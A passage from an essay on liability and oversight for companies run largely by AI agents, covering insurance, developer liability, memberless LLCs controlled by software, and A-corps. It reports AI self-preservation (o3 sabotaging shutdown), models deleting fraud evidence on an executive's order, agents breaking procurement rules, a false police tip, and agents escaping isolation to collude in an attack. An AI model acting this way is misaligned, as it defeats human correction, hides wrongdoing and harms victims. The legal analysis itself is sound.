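Without the precaution, the expected harm is 2% of $50 million, or $1 million a year. With it, the expected harm is $250,000. Spending $300,000 on the precaution therefore prevents $750,000 of harm a year, which leaves society $450,000 better off. But the company can't lose more than $1 million, so its own expected loss falls only from $20,000 to $5,000. The owners would spend $300,000 to save $15,000, so they don't take the precaution.

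This calculation assumes strict liability. Under negligence, the owners have a stronger reason to be careful, as Shavell points out, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing at all. If the $300,000 precaution counts as reasonable care, the savings are:

| Company's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| $10 million | $150,000 | $200,000 |
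| $17 million | $255,000 | $340,000 |
| $50 million | $750,000 | $1 million |

The precaution pays for itself once the company has $20 million under strict liability, or $15 million under negligence. Strict liability spares the customer from having to prove fault, but it gives a company with $17 million less reason to be careful than negligence does.

This calculation doesn't depend on the number of employees. A company with 200 employees and $1 million would also skip the precaution, while a company whose two founders kept $50 million in it would pay for the precaution. Medvi had only two employees, but it could have had a lot to lose if its owners left the profits in the company.

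Companies with few employees often have few assets too. A company that rents its AI agents and buys everything else from suppliers doesn't need a factory or much equipment that a court could seize, and its owners can take out the profits each year. AI agents also let such a company serve far more customers than its few employees could alone, so the possible harm grows while the assets stay small. The owners would lose the value of the business if it failed, which gives them some extra reason to be careful. But if they can set up the same AI agents under a new name in a week, that value may not be large.

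The judgment-proof problem also keeps harmful businesses going. Suppose the supplement company earns $600,000 a year before these costs. With the precaution, it produces a net benefit of $50,000 after subtracting $300,000 for the precaution and $250,000 in expected harm. Without the precaution, expected harm exceeds earnings by $400,000 a year, yet the owners expect to keep $580,000.

### Making the owners pay

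Courts sometimes ignore the separation between a company and its owners, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. They usually do so only when the owners have abused the company, for example by mixing its money with their own or by deliberately underfunding it. Having only two owners, or letting AI agents do the work, isn't an abuse in itself.

Piercing the veil would help some victims but probably wouldn't change the founders' behaviour. If they have $4 million of their own and are certain to lose it if the firm causes harm, the precaution saves them 1.5% of $5 million, or $75,000, still much less than the precaution costs. If they expect a court to pierce the veil in only one case in four, it saves them $30,000. Piercing works better when the owner is a large parent company that set up a small subsidiary to carry the risk.

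Founders and managers are also personally liable for wrongs they commit themselves, even when they act for the company. A founder who told the AI agent to describe the supplement as safe for everyone could owe the customer damages. It might be harder to hold a founder liable for never checking the agent's answers, unless that failure was negligent or breached a director's duty to monitor the company. Holding founders liable only for problems they knew about would encourage them not to check.

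The person's wealth still limits what the victim can collect. Shavell notes that criminal penalties can deter people who have little money to lose, because they can still lose their freedom. But prison is costly and hard to justify for a founder who was merely careless. Gervais and Nay favour limited use of criminal law against people who recklessly endanger others.

### Minimum capital

Lawmakers could require a company to hold a minimum amount of money before it may use AI agents for risky work. In the example, $20 million would be just enough to make the precaution worthwhile. But few two-person companies could raise that much, so the rule would also shut out careful founders who could easily cover their expected harm of $250,000 a year. Shavell made this objection in 1986, when US states had mostly dropped even token requirements. Kentucky, for example, had abolished its $1,000 minimum.

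In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) found that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the full harm, because setting it slightly lower admits some useful businesses with almost no loss of safety. A minimum well below $20 million wouldn't persuade the supplement company to pay for the precaution, though it would keep out the companies with the fewest assets. The money would also have to stay in the company, because a rule that checked it only on the day of registration would achieve little.

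### Compulsory insurance

Insurance is more promising because a company can pay a yearly premium without having $50 million. If insurers charge exactly the expected cost of claims, full cover costs the supplement company $1 million a year without the precaution and $250,000 with it. The owners therefore take the precaution, since it costs $300,000 and saves them $750,000 in premiums. Their total cost is $550,000, which a business earning $600,000 can afford.

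The owners wouldn't buy this cover unless a law required it, as most US states require drivers to be insured. Without insurance, the owners can lose only $1 million of the $50 million, so 98% of the premium would go toward protecting other people.

Insurance works as a remedy only if insurers can see how careful the company is. If they can't, the premium is the same whether or not the company takes precautions, and a fully insured company has no financial reason to pay for them. Insurers would expect this and charge a premium of $1 million, which would put the company out of business. Partial cover can even make a company less careful than it would be without insurance. Shavell gives the example of someone with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium and then has only $170,000 left to lose.

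AI agents may be easier to inspect than human workers in some ways. An insurer could send the company's AI agent 10,000 test questions about medicines and count the dangerous answers, which it could hardly do with a clerk, and repeat the test after each change to the model or its instructions. It could also require detailed logs, which many of the products in Staufer and colleagues' study lacked. The insurer would find it harder to check whether the founders read the cases the AI agent escalates to them. Shavell made a similar distinction between safety equipment, which insurers can verify fairly easily, and people's behavior.

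Shavell also argued that there is less need for such requirements when a company's victims are its own customers. People who know that a product is risky will pay less for it, so the company already has a reason to make it safer. But this depends on what the customers know, and in the supplement case the company's own AI agent gave them false information.

### How insurers treat AI

Insurers, by contrast, have been moving to limit cover for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from businesses' general liability cover. The broadest clause excludes bodily injury, property damage and claims such as defamation, while a narrower one excludes only claims such as defamation. If the supplement company's policy had the broadest clause, the insurer could refuse to pay for the customer's bleeding,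 but under the narrower one the company might still be covered.

W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has drafted an even wider exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It would apply to almost any claim connected with the use of AI. Because these clauses are optional, two companies that use the same AI agent can have very different cover, and a founder may not learn that their policy excludes AI claims until a customer sues.

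Insurers fear that many customers will claim at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies like the supplement seller, none of which takes the precaution. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year, costing $1 billion, and a bad year might bring 30. If the companies all use the same AI model and one fault affects them all, the insurer might pay nothing for decades and then face 1,000 claims for $50 billion. The average annual cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve in the second case.

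Some insurers see AI as a new market instead. Munich Re has offered cover for the performance of AI systems for several years. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling policies through Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems. The policies cover losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. They require someone to measure the tool's performance, and Shavell's argument depends on such measurement. However, a policy of this kind might not pay out if an AI agent gives dangerous answers at the expected rate.

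If lawmakers made insurance compulsory while most insurers excluded AI, they would in effect ban small companies from using AI agents for any work that required insurance. They could avoid this by requiring less than full cover or by having the state pay for the largest losses, as some countries do for terrorism and nuclear accidents. Either choice would leave part of the risk with victims or taxpayers.

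### Making the developer pay

The developer of the AI model may be the only business involved that could pay $50 million. It may also be able to prevent the harm more cheaply. If it spends $3 million making its model refuse or check dangerous health questions, and 1,000 companies use the model for such work, the cost is $3,000 per company instead of $300,000. Gabison and Xian note that this is a standard argument for holding liable whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost, and that users often can't find or repair a defect in an AI agent.

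Developers can try to pass the cost back by writing contracts that require business customers to cover any claims. But a company with $1 million couldn't pay most of a $50 million claim, so the developer would still have a reason to make its model safer.

Holding the developer even partly liable could make a large difference to the victim. In California, each defendant who shares the blame can be made to pay all of the economic losses, such as medical bills, but only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. Suppose the customer is also entitled to $100,000 for pain, and a jury puts 70% of the blame on the supplement company and 30% on the developer. If the company has no money, the developer owes the full $400,000 for economic losses and $30,000 for pain, so the customer gets $430,000 of the $500,000. If the jury finds the developer did nothing wrong, the customer gets nothing.

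The main argument against relying on developers is that they control only part of the risk. They can't see every instruction founders write or check every supplement founders sell. If developers had to pay for all the harm, founders would have even less reason to be careful, and developers might raise prices for everyone or refuse to serve health businesses. Gabison and Xian point out that developers resist liability because they can't anticipate how customers will use their systems. They suggest that developers and customers share the risk by contract once courts and lawmakers clarify who is liable for what.

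The EU directive gives victims a claim against developers but doesn't require anyone to have insurance. If the liable businesses are insolvent or no longer exist, member states may set up a compensation scheme, preferably without public money. Such a scheme would help the injured customer, but it would give the next pair of founders a reason to hire the pharmacists only if companies paid into it according to the risk they created.

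## Whether a company can exist without a responsible human

The supplement company had two founders, so a court could ask what they had tested and a regulator could ban them from running companies. US company law doesn't clearly guarantee that a company will always have a person who can be held responsible in these ways. How close it comes to guaranteeing this depends on the type of company.

### Directors and members

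The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires every corporation to have a board of one or more directors, each of whom must be a human being (a "natural person"). A sole director can leave almost every decision to AI agents, but the board must still direct the business unless the company's founding document gives that job to someone else.

A director who follows an AI agent's advice may have less legal protection than one who follows an accountant's. The statute protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and other people with expert knowledge. An AI agent is not a person, so this protection may not apply unless a court counts the agent's output as a company record.

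A limited liability company (LLC) is a looser form that doesn't need a board. A private contract, the operating agreement, sets out who decides what, and state law lets the owners, called members, write almost any rules they like.

### How a company could lose its last member

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that this freedom lets software run an LLC with no people in it. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he traces the idea partly to a colleague whose employer raised salaries through a bulk computer process. Possibly no human knew the colleague's new salary, but the employer still owed it. The other source was company law, which had become so flexible that a business seemed able to operate without human members.

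Bayern's first essay on the idea, *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), started from Bitcoin. Banks have to identify their customers, but anyone or anything with the right digital key can spend bitcoins. Bayern pointed out that a program managing vending machines could therefore keep its own earnings. It still couldn't own a building or sign a lease, because the law doesn't recognise software as a party to anything, but an LLC can do both.

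Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software, and any machines it needs, to the company.
4. The founder leaves.

The company could still own property, make contracts and sue. It would have to obey the same laws as any other company, and the state could dissolve it. But nobody inside the company would have the right to overrule the software. The software could be simple, but it would need a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default. The founder could arrange this in advance by putting a lawyer on retainer.

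Most of the argument is about step four. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that several states have followed, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule, which the operating agreement can change. Even if that reading is wrong, a dissolved company continues to exist while it winds up, which can take years, and during that time it can still sue and sell its assets.

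### Whether courts would stop it

The lawyer Matthew Scherer thinks courts would not recognise an LLC without members. According to Bayern, Scherer relies largely on definitions. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so Scherer argues that an LLC without members is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that this definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another part of the statute sets out when an LLC can survive the loss of its last member. Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for finding a member. Lawyers use such rules to create "shelf" companies, which they register in advance and keep until a client needs one.

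Shelf companies weaken Scherer's argument but don't refute it. A legislature that allows a company to exist before it has an owner hasn't necessarily agreed to allow one that will never have an owner.

Scherer's broader objection is that the result is absurd. Bayern asks what a court would do about it. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out who controls the owner. The neighbours have lost nothing, and it would be odd to let the seller take back the house and keep the money. The example is convenient, though, because nobody has been hurt. If the company had injured someone and couldn't pay, a court would have a much better reason to look for a responsible human. It might start with the founder, who would still be liable for having set the company up carelessly, even after leaving it.

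Bayern's workarounds are harder to rebut than the reading of the statutes. A founder could create two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and then leave both. Each company would then have a member, but no human would be in charge of either. Or the founder could pay 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum to become members and require 990 of them to approve any interference with the software. Eleven refusals would block a change, and Bayern suggests paying 20 members to promise to vote no. A court that insisted on human members would have to decide how much power those members need, and ordinary LLCs already have supermajority rules and deadlocks.

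If one US state allowed companies without a responsible human, those companies could operate in other states too, because US courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs. A company that is valid in Virginia, for example, can operate in Ohio. In a post for the University of Oxford's law blogs, Bayern (2019) concluded that "autonomous entities are already out of the bag" and that only a fundamental overhaul of business law would prevent them.

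There is no well-known example of an LLC that has lost its last member and carried on under software. Bayern said in the 2021 interview that the possibility was not merely speculative. Such a company could exist without anyone noticing, because operating agreements are private and a founder could give the state a false name. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise "decentralised autonomous organisations", which make decisions through a consensus algorithm, but these usually have human participants who vote. All the AI-run businesses in Andon Labs' trials had Andon Labs or a client behind them.

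### LoPucki's warning

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepted that Bayern's method works and was alarmed by it. LoPucki expected companies without human controllers to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human helps most. Police can't arrest software or deter it with prison. The software can also copy itself, and one company can form others and put more software in charge of them. LoPucki imagined an anonymous LLC that matches hired killers with customers and launders its fees through layers of other companies.

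This argument about advantage is persuasive. An honest gift shop gains almost nothing from having no owner, and it loses someone who can sign the lease. Those most interested in a company that nobody controls will often be people who don't want to be found. Honest uses exist, such as a fund whose donors want to award prizes by a fixed rule that none of them can later override, but they seem rare.

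Criminals don't need Bayern's method to hide, however, because an anonymous company with a human owner already conceals a great deal. A company run by software also has to make money. LoPucki reported that most commentators thought programs as sophisticated as the champion chess and Go programs could run profitable businesses. Much more capable AI agents have since lost money on a shop, a café and 15 online start-ups. Those losses may be little comfort, since the agents' main weakness was finding willing customers, which a fraud doesn't need.

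LoPucki also doubted that any government could fix the problem alone. States earn fees by registering companies, so they compete to offer undemanding rules, and a company that dislikes a new rule can move its registration elsewhere. States would also have trouble enforcing a ban on companies without human controllers if they don't know who controls the companies they register.

### Why owners are already hard to find

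US states require very little information to form an LLC. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware's form requires the address of a registered office and the name and address of a registered agent, the person or firm that accepts legal papers for the company. Wyoming asks for the company's name and similar details about its registered agent. Neither state asks who owns the company, so neither could tell an injured customer who the owner is. The registered agent is often a business that serves thousands of other companies.

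Congress tried to fill this gap with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required most small companies to report their real owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury. The reports were for police, regulators and banks, not the public. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, along with US citizens and residents who own foreign ones. Only certain foreign companies still have to report. An LLC formed in Delaware therefore doesn't have to report, whether it has one owner or none.

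Banks are now a stronger check than the states. Before lending to an LLC, a bank will typically look it up in the state's register, identify the people who manage it and confirm that they have authority. A company with no members would struggle to pass these checks, though it could still hold and spend bitcoin. The bank's records are more useful to the police than to the company's customers, who would usually have to sue to see them.

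### The A-corp

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want the law to allow companies run by AI agents, provided that people own them openly. They call such a company an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, and intend it to solve two problems of identity.

One difficulty is tying each act to a human. In the story about the slow internet connection, the investigators can't tell whose AI agent approved the illegal route, so they can't look into whether its user or its maker was careless. Everyone involved also has a reason to keep AI agents untraceable, since an owner can't be sued over an agent that nobody can trace.

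The other problem is telling AI agents apart. Arbel and colleagues think people will often be unable to foresee or prevent what their AI agents do, so the law should also be able to deter the agents themselves, which requires punishing the right one. They compare this to identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change how Betty behaves. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, the law has to punish both. Similarly, whether seventeen copies of an AI model count as one wrongdoer or seventeen depends on whether they share a goal.

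Experiments suggest that this is a practical question. Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instructions said to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when warned that no other copy of them existed. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models treat a copy's survival as partly their own survival.

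In outline, a person would form an A-corp and be listed as its owner on a public register. A sale of the company would take effect only when the register showed it, as with land in many places. The A-corp could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The owner would give an AI manager a secret digital key for signing the company's actions. The manager could also issue limited certificates to other AI agents, such as one that lets an agent read messages but not send money, or one that allows purchases of up to $100. A supplier's computer would check each certificate against the register in a fraction of a second, much as a web browser checks that a bank's website is genuine.

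If the supplement company were an A-corp, its supplier could see at once whether the AI agent placing an order had authority to spend $5,000. The company couldn't later claim that an AI agent had exceeded its instructions, because the law would treat anything signed with the company's certificate as the company's own act. The signatures would also make each order traceable to the AI manager and the owner.

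The owner would normally have limited liability. Arbel and colleagues argue that this would encourage people to use A-corps, and they see little point in punishing owners for harm they couldn't have prevented. Owners would still be liable for giving harmful orders or for their own negligence, and courts could pierce the corporate veil if an owner had left the A-corp without adequate money. If these rules proved too lenient, lawmakers could make owners fully liable.

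Under the A-corp proposal, the law would eventually require AI agents that act in public to use an A-corp, and require businesses to check the agents' certificates. A business that didn't check might share liability for any harm the agent caused. The proposal includes these requirements because voluntary use probably wouldn't be enough. A pedestrian can't choose which AI agent drives the car that hits them, and a money launderer would rather deal with someone anonymous. Lawmakers could begin with risky fields such as finance and health care.

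### Weak points in the signatures and the register

The certificates suit contracts better than accidents or crimes. A supplier can refuse an unsigned order, but an AI agent can break into a network without presenting a certificate. Arbel and colleagues write that without the certificate, an A-corp has legally done nothing. Taken literally, that would let an A-corp avoid responsibility by leaving its worst acts unsigned. They propose penalties for AI agents that operate outside the system, but the law would also need a rule that an A-corp answers for unsigned acts by software it runs. Proving who ran the software would still be as hard as it is now.

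A signature also shows who had authority, but not whether the act was wise. In the supplement case, everyone already knows whose website gave the dangerous answer, so a certificate would add little unless the AI agent had passed the question to other companies' agents.

The register can name the wrong person, because an owner who wants to hide can pay a stand-in to be listed instead, as people already do with ordinary companies. It also isn't clear how public the names would be, and an injured customer would need to see them. Arbel and colleagues call for open ownership, but they also compare the certificate to a credit card, which lets a shop take payment while the bank keeps the cardholder's details.

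LoPucki's point about companies moving to places with lax rules applies here too. Arbel and colleagues answer that AI agents need customers and computing power, so a large country can demand registration from anyone who wants access to its markets or data centres. That seems right for businesses that sell openly in the United States, but it's less convincing for an AI agent that can do its work with a downloadable model on a rented computer abroad.

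### Whether sanctions would work on an A-corp

The boldest claim is that A-corps would respond to punishment. An AI agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal, and an A-corp would be its lawful way to hold them. A court fine would make the goal harder to reach, so AI managers would avoid fines and give important keys only to AI agents that share their aims. Managers that chose badly would waste the company's assets until it could no longer pay for the computing they run on. Over time, each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent with steady goals, even if nobody could say how many AI agents were inside.

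Arbel and colleagues respond to the objection that legal penalties for AI agents treat software as human. They argue that an agent only has to change course when a penalty makes one route to its goal worse, as AI agents do when a tool is slow or unavailable. It doesn't have to fear a fine or want anything in the way people do. Arbel and colleagues have also put a simulation online in which language models change their behaviour as the legal penalties change.

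That reply works only if the goals are fairly stable. Hadfield and Koh cite research that challenges the idea that language models have stable preferences. Luna, the AI manager of Andon Market, forgot its own attendance policy for months, and it could forget a fine in the same way. Better memory would help, but some AI agents also have short jobs. If an agent's only goal is to book a flight, taking away its money afterward is no punishment.

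Even a perfectly rational A-corp would often ignore the harm it does to others because, like the supplement company, it can't lose more than it has. Replacing human managers with more calculating AI managers could make that problem worse.

Competition doesn't necessarily favour A-corps that obey the law, either. It removes those that run out of money, including badly managed ones, but not those that profit from harm without getting caught. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. If buyers can't reliably recognise machines that are too prone to copying themselves, those machines take over, and people end up with nothing to consume. The model is deliberately extreme and isn't about A-corps, but it shows that competition may leave survivors that people wouldn't have chosen.

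An AI manager also has less to lose from a fine if its goals differ from the owner's, because the owner can take out the profits or close the company. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might let a successful AI manager spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. That would restore the manager's incentive to avoid fines, but it would mean paying software to pursue aims that its owner doesn't share.

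They also consider an AI agent that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. They argue that A-corps would at least keep its wealth where courts can see and seize it, that being able to get rich lawfully would make it less tempted to break the law, and that other A-corps would have reason to defend a system they profit from. The first argument is the strongest. The other two assume that the misbehaving A-corp is not much stronger than the rest and that the rest don't join it. They respond to the fear that people would gradually lose influence to A-corps by arguing that governments could still tax and regulate A-corps.

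### Registration, personhood and bans

A simpler scheme would register every AI agent to a person or company that is liable for it. Hadfield and Koh ask what legal infrastructure is needed to make AI agents behave well, and Hadfield has favoured registration. Registration would work somewhat like a car's number plate. A person harmed by an agent could find someone to sue without anyone having to decide whether AI agents have goals or how many there were.

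Arbel and colleagues object that holding only the human liable for an AI agent's actions is like holding Walmart liable for an employee's murders but letting the employee go free. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Walmart can't rewrite an employee's character or test 10,000 copies of them before opening a store, whereas the people who make and use AI agents can do something close to both. Even when nobody could have prevented a particular mistake, liability can discourage people from using AI agents for jobs where mistakes do a lot of damage. The registered person may still be poor or a stand-in, so registration doesn't remove the need for insurance.

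Another option is to make AI agents legal persons in their own right. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The EU has not created such a status. The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch argued in 2025 that AI agents were too limited, and too dependent on consulting people, to make it attractive. Arbel and colleagues reply that this argument already feels dated, but staff had to step in repeatedly in most of the real businesses that AI agents have run. Legal personhood would also leave open which copies of the software make up the person, whereas an A-corp at least has a registered number and a bank balance.

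| Arrangement | Human on record | Whose assets a victim can normally claim |
|---|---|---|
| LLC with no members | None after the founder leaves | The company's |
| A-corp | The owner | The A-corp's |
| AI agent registered to a liable person | The registered person, or whoever runs the registered company | The registered person's or company's |
| AI agent as a legal person | None required | The AI agent's |

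Only registration automatically gives the victim a claim on someone besides the business. If a company registers the AI agent, limited liability can remove that advantage.

Some US states have ruled out personhood for AI. Idaho did so in a 2022 law that also covers animals and natural features, and Utah passed a similar law in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would go further by declaring that AI systems are not sentient and barring them from owning property or serving as company directors or managers. It lapses at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes it.

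Laws like Idaho's and Utah's probably wouldn't stop Bayern's company, because its legal person is the LLC, which the state already recognises, and the software only makes the decisions. Ohio's bill addresses the problem more directly, but a founder could argue that the software holds no office and that the company is only following its operating agreement. A state that wanted a human in every company could instead extend Delaware's rule for directors to LLCs. It could then give that person the power to overrule the software, whatever the operating agreement said, but it couldn't make sure that the person used it.

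## Internal checks in a company with few employees

Giving a person the power to overrule the software helps little if that person is breaking the law. Suppose the founder who sells glasses by post, with forty AI agents and no other staff, learns that a batch of lenses shatters too easily. The founder sells the batch anyway, pays the laboratory to backdate a safety certificate, and orders the agents to delete customers' complaints.

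In a company with a hundred employees, this plan could fail in several places. The payment might need a second signature. Someone in customer service might refuse to delete the complaints, or tell a regulator about them. Even if everyone went along with it, a dozen people could later testify about who gave the order. These checks are mostly a by-product of hiring people for other work, so a company can lose them without deciding to.

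### Two people for one payment

Companies separate duties so that nobody can both start and finish a risky transaction. One employee enters an invoice, another approves it, and a third compares the bank statement with the accounts. A false payment then gets through only if several people are careless or dishonest at once.

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (ACFE, 2026), a report from the professional body for fraud examiners, covers 2,402 frauds that employees, managers or owners committed against their own organisations. The median loss was $55,000 when one person was involved and $324,000 when three or more were. In 19% of cases, the main weakness was that someone had overridden an existing control.

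AI agents can do the routine payment checks. One prepares the payment, another compares it with the order and the delivery note, and the bank releases the money only when both have approved it. This should catch many forged invoices from outsiders. But the founder writes the instructions for both agents and can replace either of them, so they are not an independent check on the founder. To check the founder, one of the two approvals would have to come from someone the founder can't simply dismiss, such as an investor or an outside accountant. The company could test this safeguard by having the founder try to make a payment that the rules forbid.

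### Refusing an order

Employees do refuse orders, though not reliably. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people reported die rolls or taxable income on someone else's behalf. When told to cheat as much as possible, they complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money, while AI models complied about 60% to 95% of the time.

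Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, but the findings about the people giving instructions may stay relevant for longer. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting to a machine by setting a dial between accuracy and profit, only about 15% chose full accuracy. Similarly, an owner who tells AI agents to maximise profit may get unlawful conduct without ever ordering it.

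*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested a much more serious order. Each of 16 models monitored staff messages at an invented trading firm. An employee found evidence of fraud, went to see the chief executive, and then wrote to a colleague from the basement, bleeding and asking for help. The chief executive told the model to delete the employee's messages. The model deleted evidence in 105 of 160 runs, only refused in 39, and tried to get help in 16. OpenAI's GPT 4.1 deleted the messages in all ten runs, while the newer GPT 5.2 tried to get help in all ten. The models had instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits, and some may have suspected a test.

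Ordinary business pressure can make a model break a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models, ten of them open-weight, choose a supplier of printer toner. A state regulation covered purchases over $1,000 and favoured certified suppliers, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. Each model's average compliance across different wordings and fines was between 43.5% and 89.5%. When a manager had given blanket permission to use any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine.

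A small fine could make compliance worse than no fine. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed when told that the regulation required certified suppliers, but only 34% of the time when also told that there was a small fine and an audit was unlikely. The fine seems to have worked as a price, as it did in a study of ten daycare centres, where more parents came late at the six that introduced a fine.

People are not always the better check. Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026), in *Copyright-Bench*, compared 11 models with 176 people who had to choose pictures for websites, merchandise and presentations. Free pictures were always available. These are the shares of tasks in which they chose a copyrighted one:

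| Instruction | People | Proprietary models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of copyright | 33–40% | 38–44% | 45–50% |
| Respect copyright | 0–7% | 10–18% | 18–25% |
| Hurry, and don't worry about licences | 46–50% | 20–38% | 52–67% |

The proprietary models were better than people at resisting an instruction to ignore the law, which is closer to what a check on the founder has to do, though people were much better at following an instruction to respect it.

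Employees and AI agents differ more in what happens after they refuse. A founder has to persuade or dismiss an employee who refuses, and a dismissed employee still knows what the order was. If an AI agent refuses, the founder can reword the request or switch to another model within minutes, and nobody else hears about it. In Rivasseau's January 2026 experiment, 12 of the 16 models deleted evidence at least some of the time. To show that an AI agent can replace an employee as an internal check, a test would have to measure whether the founder can get the job done some other way after the agent refuses.

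### Reporting a crime

Organisations discovered 43% of the frauds in ACFE's study through tips, and 55% of those tips came from employees. Employees' tips therefore uncovered about 24% of all the frauds, compared with 15% for internal audit. Customers supplied 21% of the tips and suppliers 11%, so people outside a company with no staff might still report fraud there. But they would see less than employees do, and they might not know where to report it. Only 24% of the organisations with fewer than 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 85% of larger ones.

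These frauds were against the employer. When a company cheats its customers instead, an employee who reports it may put their own job and their colleagues' jobs at risk. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), studied frauds by large US companies and found that employees brought about 17% of them to light. That is a smaller share, but still more than auditors or the US securities regulator uncovered.

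An AI agent sees more of a company's business than most employees do, and it has no job to lose, but it might report things that didn't happen. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam and, according to *Fortune*, called the two months it took to detect and report the mistake "unacceptable". Anthropic has staff who study its models' behaviour. A founder with forty AI agents and no such staff could easily take longer.

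Even if AI agents rarely reported lawful orders by mistake, they would overwhelm the police with false reports. Suppose they handle 100 million orders a week, of which 1,000 are criminal. If they report 80% of the criminal orders and wrongly report one in 1,000 lawful orders, the police get 800 true reports and about 100,000 false ones. For most reports to be true, the agents would have to wrongly report fewer than one in 125,000 lawful orders.

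An AI agent would probably do better to report suspected crimes to someone outside the founder's control, such as a firm that runs a hotline, who could investigate before calling the police. Mixing staged crimes into the agent's ordinary work would show how many it reports and how often it wrongly accuses someone.

### Checks that fail together

A second check is worth much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share *p* of bad payments, and the correlation between their mistakes is *ρ*. The share that both miss is

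*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors (*p*) and their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. If the correlation between their misses (*ρ*) is 0.5, 5.5% get past both, and if they always miss the same errors, the full 10% do.

Adding more copies of one model to check payments may barely help. Suppose 4% of bad payments exploit a flaw that every copy shares, and each copy independently misses 6.25% of the remaining bad payments. One copy misses 10% of all bad payments, two together miss 4.4%, and ten still miss 4.0%. Hadfield and Koh describe a similar condition for markets in which AI agents do the shopping. The agents' mistakes don't distort prices if the market is large and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero, but they do if the agents are all biased in the same direction.

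A company can use models from different developers, but these may share weaknesses too. Okamoto and colleagues tested twelve models from eleven developers. None of the models complied with the regulation more than 9% of the time when the prompt mentioned it without telling them to obey it, the fine was small, and an employee was in a hurry.

AI agents can also work together when they are supposed to be separate. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated during a security test found a way to share a message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They recognised that this was outside their task, but they expected it to help the group and were inclined to help their peers. Many had tasks that were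 impossible to complete honestly, so the incident doesn't show how often AI agents in an accounts department would collude, but it does mean that a company can't assume they won't.

### Legal duties that start at a number of employees

Many employment laws exempt small companies to spare them the cost of complying. Coverage under the first four laws in this table depends on the number of workers, while coverage under the others depends on something else.

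| Law | Where it starts | Main duty | Company with ten employees and $1 billion in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act | 15 employees | No discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin | Exempt |
| US Family and Medical Leave Act | 50 employees | Up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave in most cases | Exempt |
| US WARN Act | 100 employees, usually not counting part-timers | 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs | Exempt |
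| EU Whistleblower Directive | 50 workers | An internal channel for reporting breaches of EU law | Exempt, except in finance and some other fields |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Sales of about $25 million, or data on 100,000 consumers or households | Letting people see and delete their personal data | Covered if it does business in California |
| EU Digital Services Act, strictest tier for platforms | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Risk assessments and yearly independent audits | Covered if it has enough users |
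| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations to train a model | Testing the model and reporting serious incidents | Covered if it develops such a model |

Some of these exemptions matter less than they seem to. California's discrimination and family leave laws start at five employees, and another federal law bans racial discrimination in contracts, including employment contracts, whatever the employer's size. The WARN Act counts employees before the layoffs, so a company that cuts its staff from 110 to 10 still has to give notice, while a company that never had more than 10 employees has no such layoffs to give notice of.

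Title VII also protects job applicants, however, and a company with ten employees might use an AI agent to turn down 50,000 of them. Those applicants would have no claim under Title VII if the agent rejected them for their religion.

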